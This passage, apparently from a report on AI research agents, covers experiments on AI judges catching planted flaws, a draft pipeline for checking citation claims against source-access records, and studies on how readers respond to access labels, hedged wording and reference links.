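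Grading a whole report is hard even for strong models. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records of agents' work and planted a single flaw in each, with 140 flaws in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in finished reports. Fourteen models then scored the original and flawed versions separately, and a model succeeded on a pair only if it gave the original a higher score.

| Planted flaw | Best judge | Success rate |
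|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Finished report | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These results are poor, but they don't mean the judges were guessing. A tie counted as a failure, so a judge that noticed nothing and gave both versions the same score would have succeeded 0 percent of the time. The models are also several releases old.

AI judges did better when they looked at one part of a report at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate on reports rose from 38 to 55 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 33 to 57 percent. This is a good reason to check claims one by one, although both judges still missed over 40 percent of the flaws.

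A model may find it easier to answer a narrower question, such as whether a passage supports a statement. Munin's developers use a small model that does this to measure how well answers match their sources. They first tested it on answers in which people had marked the unsupported parts. Given one sound and one flawed answer to a question, the model would rank them correctly about 95 percent of the time. On two other kinds of text, including summaries, that fell to 71 and 72 percent. A research report is more like a summary than a short answer, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

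### A draft check, step by step

The check below combines the rules on access, wording and abstention. Steps marked "code" are mechanical, and steps marked "model" depend on the model's judgment, which may be wrong.

```
FOR each claim about a source in the draft:               [model]
  REPEAT up to three times:
    look up the access record for the citation            [code]
    IF there is no record:
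      delete the claim and go to the next one             [code]

    classify the claim: topic, result, method, absence... [model]
    IF the access level rules out this type of claim:     [code]
      supported = no
    ELSE:
      compare the claim with the stored text and
        quote the sentence that supports it               [model]
      IF the quote is not in the stored text:             [code]
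        supported = no

    IF supported and the attribution fits the level:      [code]
      keep the claim and go to the next one
    ELSE IF supported:
      rewrite the attribution                             [model]
    ELSE IF the search for a fuller copy is still open:   [code]
      retrieve more text and update the record            [code]
    ELSE:
      rewrite as a narrower claim the text supports       [model]

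  IF the claim has not passed:
    delete it and log the reason                          [code]
```

Every rewritten claim is checked again, because rewriting can introduce errors. A claim that something is absent from a paper is the only exception to the quotation rule, because no single sentence can support it. The model has to search the whole text instead.

Suppose the draft contains the sentence "Marlow and Okafor showed that amber glasses help shift workers sleep longer and have no side effects." The agent has only the abstract and has run out of places to look for a fuller copy. The model splits the sentence into two claims.

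On the first pass, the model finds that the abstract covers only nurses and narrows the claim to say that nurses slept 23 minutes longer per day after four weeks. On the second, the text supports the claim, but the software rejects "Marlow and Okafor showed" as too strong for an abstract. The model changes it to "the abstract reports," and the claim passes on the third attempt.

The software rules out the claim about side effects because the agent doesn't have the full text. After the last attempt, it deletes the claim and adds a standard sentence stating that the abstract doesn't mention side effects.

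The mechanical steps are reliable only if the records are. Of the other steps, finding the claims is the riskiest, because no later step checks a claim the model misses. Some are easy to miss, such as "later trials confirmed this," which names no source. As a safeguard, the software can submit for checking every sentence that contains a citation or the name of an author in the access records, even if the model missed it.

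Comparing the claim with the saved text is the other weak point, because even a genuine quotation may not support the claim. The model also has to catch most exaggerations at this step. It should use the saved text itself, because an agent's notes may already contain the error.

A sentence that draws on several sources, such as "Most trials found a benefit," needs a separate check because it has no single access record. The software can gather the records of all the trials, and the model can check the count against their stored texts. If a check deletes a claim that a conclusion depends on, the agent has to revise the conclusion too. For statements about the research as a whole, such as "this report draws on 60 papers," the software can insert the breakdown: 15 read in full, 38 as abstracts and 7 as snippets.

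Nobody appears to have tested this check as a whole. A developer could borrow the method of *Time to REFLECT* by taking reports that people have verified, changing "nurses" to "shift workers" or "the abstract reports" to "the trial proved," and counting how many of the changes the check catches. It is just as important to count the unchanged claims that the check deletes or weakens without reason, because each one makes the report less useful.

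## What readers do with access labels and hedges

Once a draft has passed its checks, the software can print an access label beside each citation. The label helps only if readers notice it, understand it and adjust how much they rely on the claim. Nobody appears to have tested whether they do. The closest experiments tested other cues about how much to trust an AI's answer, such as links, confidence ratings, hedged wording and colored highlights. These cues often changed how much people trusted an answer, but less often helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

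### How research tools show access today

Elicit, a research assistant that searches more than 138 million papers, labels every paper in its results. Part of the label gives the paper's origin, such as a search or the user's own library. The rest gives its content status, which has four possible values:

| Content status | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Full text | Elicit has the whole paper and can extract data from it |
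| Full text from Library | A search found the paper, and Elicit matched it to a PDF in the user's library |
| PDF link available | Elicit knows where the PDF is but couldn't download it, usually because the publisher restricts automated access |
| Abstract only | Elicit hasn't yet tried to get the full text, or it tried and failed |

The label "abstract only" doesn't tell a reader whether the agent tried and failed to get the full text or never tried, so the reader can't judge whether searching for it is worthwhile. An access record that lists failed attempts would show which happened. None of the four access labels fits a paper that the agent received cut off halfway.

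The labels also help users find papers whose full text they still need to supply. A user who sees "PDF link available" can download the file and upload it to Elicit, or install a browser extension that fetches papers through a library subscription. According to Elicit, the extension retrieves roughly 30 percent more papers even for users without a subscription.

Elicit also counts the papers it couldn't read. In its systematic reviews, papers that pass abstract screening can go on to full-text screening. The results then include a breakdown of the papers that dropped out because Elicit had no full text for them. The user can still include these papers based on their abstracts.

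Human reviewers have a similar convention. PRISMA, a set of reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, includes a flow diagram that follows papers from the first search to the final selection. In the 2020 version, one box gives the number of reports the reviewers sought and another the number they couldn't retrieve, so readers can quickly see how many reports the review is missing. A research agent would need at least one more box, because it may cite the abstract of a paper it couldn't retrieve in full.

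In *How deep is your deep research?*, the publisher Elsevier describes its research assistant, LeapSpace, which draws on over 25 million full texts and 107 million records from Scopus, Elsevier's database of abstracts and citations. LeapSpace's reports may cite a full text or a Scopus record, depending on which supports the statement. For each claim, a reader can open the excerpt behind it, get help judging whether the excerpt supports the claim, and see whether other research agrees. Elsevier wrote this account to promote the product, and it includes no data on how often readers use these features or whether the features help them catch more errors.

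### Labels on a source, a citation or a whole report

A label can go in three places. The table shows the same passage about the nurses' trial with each kind of label.

| Place | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Source | In the text: "Nurses with amber glasses slept 23 minutes longer per day after four weeks (Marlow and Okafor, 2024)." In the reference list: "Marlow and Okafor (2024), 'Amber glasses and daytime sleep in night-shift nurses.' Agent read: abstract." |
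| Citation | "Nurses with amber glasses slept 23 minutes longer per day after four weeks (Marlow and Okafor, 2024; from the abstract)." |
| Whole report | The text and reference list carry no labels. A note at the top reads: "This report cites 60 works. The agent read 15 in full, 38 as abstracts and 7 as search snippets." |

Elicit labels sources, and PRISMA's diagram describes a whole review. LeapSpace comes closest to labeling individual citations, because readers can open the excerpt behind a particular claim.

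A source label is the easiest to produce, but it can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the agent obtained the full text of the nurses' trial but took the 23-minute figure from the abstract without checking the later results. The reference list would say "full text," although the agent relied only on the abstract for that figure. A citation label avoids this problem but appears many more times. A note on the whole report takes little space and gives a fair picture of the research, but readers can't tell which claims it affects.

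Readers will probably miss labels that they have to look for. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) measured how often users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Users were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

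People describe themselves as more careful than that. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. About 95 percent said they check answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always do. Readers who don't check will still see a label in the sentence itself, but they mostly won't see one in a pop-up.

### Links earn trust even when they are broken

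Even a citation without a label affects readers. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. They rated how much they trusted each answer and said whether they would share it with a friend.

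Li and Aral showed some participants answers with reference links and randomly varied whether the links were valid or invalid (broken or invented). Links raised trust and willingness to share, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six.

This is a strong argument for some kind of access label. If readers trust a link that leads nowhere, they will presumably also trust a link to a real paper that the agent knows only from a snippet. Without a label, they can't tell that the agent saw only the snippet.

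Some participants in the experiment saw answers with highlights that showed how certain the AI was, with orange for low certainty and, in some versions, green for high certainty. Highlighting lowered trust with or without green, but more when it was all orange. Participants who saw highlights also clicked less and spent less time on the results than those who saw the plain AI answer, while those who saw links clicked more and spent longer. A warning may therefore make readers trust an answer less without leading them to check it.

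Li and Aral measured trust but not whether people's beliefs were accurate afterwards. The highlights expressed the AI's uncertainty about its answer, and readers may respond differently to a plain statement that the AI read an abstract.

### Less trust, the same reliance

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested *PaperTrail*, an interface that gives readers far more detail than an access label. It splits an AI's answer and the papers behind it into single claims, then matches the two sets. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching claim in the paper, along with its evidence. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

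The comparison interface had ordinary citations, and clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the source text. The participants were 26 NASA researchers and engineers who weren't familiar with the four Mars exploration papers used in the test. Each person used both interfaces. They edited an AI-written synthesis of the papers in one task and an AI-written defense of one paper against critical reviewers in the other.

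| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance, where 1 means no edits | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

People trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with ordinary citations, but kept about as much of its text. With ordinary citations, those who trusted the AI more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but this link disappeared with PaperTrail.

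Over half of the participants blamed a lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question that wasn't in its prepared list. One participant reported relying on the AI more than usual because of the time limit. People might have longer to check in ordinary work, though many people read AI reports because they're short of time.

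The measure of reliance is also crude. It compares the words in the AI's draft with those in the edited version, so a person who checks a sentence and finds it correct scores the same as one who never checks it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't report how many errors remained in the edited texts, and they excluded 12 of the 38 participants for reasons such as rushing or giving up on the slow system. The study is decent evidence that doubt alone didn't lead to rewriting, but it doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone catch mistakes.

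An access label gives readers much less information than PaperTrail does. PaperTrail's panel of evidence didn't change behavior, so a two-word label probably won't either, although it takes far less effort to read.

### Experiments on hedged wording

Research on hedging is a little more encouraging. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with 404 people that compared ways for an AI to express uncertainty. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

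The AI models of 2024 are long out of date, but the contrast in wording is still relevant. "The abstract reports" is impersonal and expresses no doubt. It warns only readers who know that abstracts leave things out, so it may have even less effect than "It's not clear, but...".

More recent work suggests that hedges help when they reflect real uncertainty. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how often AI answers are right, especially when the explanations are long. Wording that matched the model's own confidence brought people's estimates closer to the truth. The effect of length complicates the use of careful wording, because the most careful reports in the claim-smoothing study were also longer than the ordinary ones.

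The largest experiment, by Warren and colleagues, involved 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, a physics calculation, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong. Most screenshots included a cue, such as a confidence label, a percentage, icons for sources, or icons combined with confident or doubtful wording.

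People who saw a high-confidence cue rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence cue rated it at 3.62. The researchers paired cues with both right and wrong answers, so the experiment measures how closely people follow a cue. Participants didn't follow the cues very closely, and their ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no cue. Confidence cues also seemed to have less effect on the medical question, where they might matter most.

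The screenshots may have understated the effect. Participants had nothing to click and no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the cues. Someone about to repeat a claim in a grant application would presumably pay more attention.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied when people accept an AI partner's contributions to a shared task. In one condition, the researchers hedged exactly the contributions that were wrong. Acceptance of those errors fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of correct contributions barely changed. In another condition, the AI's own uncertainty determined which contributions were hedged, and 13 of the 42 hedged contributions were correct. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the errors it hedged and 18 points on correct contributions, but neither change was statistically significant.

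This is a problem for access labels, because a claim based only on an abstract can still be correct. Suppose a report has 38 such claims and six are wrong. If all 38 carried a warning, 32 of the warnings would be false alarms, a far worse ratio than in the condition where hedging failed to separate right from wrong. Readers can use an access label to see where errors are harder to rule out, but if they treat it as an error signal, they will soon learn to ignore it.

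Models' own hedges aren't a good substitute for access labels, which are at least backed by a log. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 percent of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for unhedged ones, so a hedge was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong.

### Objections and replies

The PaperTrail study is the best support for the clutter objection. Its designers aimed to keep the interface easy to use, but one participant called it "cluttered" on a small laptop screen, and some of its windows showed only a line or two. Repeated wording that reflects how much of a source the agent read could tire readers in a similar way.

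But extra information doesn't have to slow readers down. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI answers about three science articles on threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article as a PDF, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

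| Aid | Time per answer | Judgments correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (implied by the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% |

People who saw the paragraphs worked faster than those who saw the whole article, reported a lower workload and were about as accurate. This suggests printing the supporting sentence beside a claim, or at least putting it one click away. That takes the agent little extra work because the access record already contains the text. The paragraphs may have worked less well than the whole article for answers that combined several facts, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. A short excerpt from the nurses' trial would have a similar weakness, since a reader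 who sees only the four-week result has no reason to suspect there was a later one.

Readers may also stop noticing a hedge that appears everywhere. This is plausible because people sometimes ignore other aids. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), some participants ignored explanations of an AI's answers when they felt they knew the topic. Nobody seems to have tracked how readers' attention changes when they see a phrase like "the abstract reports" dozens of times, and most of these experiments showed people only a few answers, or just one.

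The best response is to vary the wording with the facts. "From the abstract, which gives no result after four weeks" is longer than "from the abstract," but the reader learns something specific to this trial. The agent could reserve the longer form for gaps that affect the claim and use a small, constant label elsewhere. Readers can skip a constant label without losing much, because they can return to it if needed.

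Readers can also mistake labels for grades. They may take "abstract only" to mean that the paper is weak, though a good trial behind a paywall would get the same label as a poor one. They may also make the opposite mistake and treat any visible marking as a sign of rigor, as people did with the invalid links. *HoT* (2025), which describes a method for highlighting the facts behind an AI's answer, warns that the highlights may fool users into accepting wrong answers. Labels that describe what the agent did, such as "agent read: abstract," should be harder to misread than colors or stars, but nobody has tested this.

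The most serious misreading is to assume that "full text" means "verified." In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that people understood "high confidence" in several incompatible ways. Some thought it meant the answer was probably right. One thought it meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again. Someone who interprets "full text" the same way will check less than if there were no label.

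The experiment by Irons and colleagues shows how harmful this could be. The researchers told participants in the AI explanation group that a different AI would check each answer. In fact, they had prompted that AI to justify the answers, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes argued against them anyway. The impression that something had checked the work was enough to weaken participants' own checking. They accepted far too many answers and trusted the AI that had produced them more than the other groups did.

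The software should label access separately from checking. "Agent read: full text" doesn't show whether the claim passed the draft check, and a report can put that in a separate label or leave it out. Elicit's "Full text" also means only that the text is available for data extraction. Most readers won't see a definition in a help page, so the label itself has to be clear.

### Labeling fewer things

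Several designs are meant to keep the benefits of labels with less clutter. None has been tested directly with access labels, but some have been tested with similar cues.

| Design | Main risk | Evidence from similar cues |
|---|---|---|
| Label every citation | Clutter | Two experiments on color-coded text |
| Label only the exceptions | Claims without a label look verified | The same experiments, and research on warnings about false news |
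| Give details only on demand | Few readers ask for them | Low rates of hovering and clicking |
| Leave out doubtful material | Readers don't know what is missing | One experiment on hidden text |
| Label only the claims that carry the conclusion | The agent picks the wrong claims | None |

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest comparison of labeling everything with labeling only exceptions, in two experiments with 208 participants in total. In the first, IBM employees read an answer about Beyoncé's films that was roughly half wrong, together with a reliable source. One design colored every phrase by how well it matched the source, another colored only the phrases that scored poorly, and a third added numerical scores. Participants gave the design that colored every phrase the highest preference ratings, and found the answer easier to check with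 it than with no coloring.

Do and colleagues measured people's opinions, not how many errors they found. Showing the scores raised average trust even though half the answer was wrong, but the average hides a more useful pattern. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of research, found that people who had at first rated the answer as accurate trusted it less after seeing the scores. The increase came from people who had been skeptical at the start.

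Labeling only exceptions has a further drawback, which misinformation researchers call the implied truth effect. When some news items carry a warning, people find the others more credible because they assume those items passed a check, according to the summary of Pennycook and colleagues' work in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that telling people how the labels work doesn't remove the effect. If a report marks only the claims that rest on abstracts, readers may take every other claim as verified.

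Labeling only the exceptions would also save little space for many research agents, because most of their sources would be exceptions. In the example with 60 works, 45 would need a label. The report could instead open with a note that the agent read abstracts except where marked, and then mark the 15 full texts. This is tidier, but readers would have to remember the note, and the labels would be on the claims they're most likely to mistake for verified ones.

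Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest adjusting the amount of detail to the question, with plain links for a simple question and the full display of claims and evidence for a complex or controversial one. They haven't tested this. It would work only if software could recognize a controversial question and readers opened the details when they appeared.

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI-written answers in which the doubtful parts were either highlighted, removed or replaced by vaguer statements. People trusted the answers more when those parts were removed or made vaguer than when they were highlighted, and thought the answers were just as good. That trust was reasonable, since human annotators had identified the false parts and the researchers had corrected the final text by hand. A research agent would make more mistakes about what to remove, as Munin's over-abstention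 suggests.

In Do and Geyer's interviews before the experiment, most people wanted a small mark wherever text was missing. In a research report, a sentence such as "The abstract doesn't mention side effects" similarly marks missing information.

The remaining design labels only the claims that the report's conclusion depends on. Suppose a report on amber glasses cites 60 works, but its conclusion depends on five trials. The agent would state in the text that it read one of the five in full, read only the abstracts of three, and saw one described only in a line of a review. The reference list would give the access levels for the other 55 works. Software can already make a reasonable attempt at finding the main conclusions, as it did in the claim-smoothing study. The labels in the text would then appear where a mistake does the most damage, and would be few enough for someone to read.

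This design could still produce an implied truth effect for the other 55 works, and the agent might overlook a claim that matters to a particular reader. A nurse, for example, may care more about a passing remark on headaches than about the conclusion. Developers could compare the design with full labeling by giving people reports with errors that only the full papers reveal. They could then count how many people open the right paper before repeating a false claim, which would be a better measure than trust ratings.
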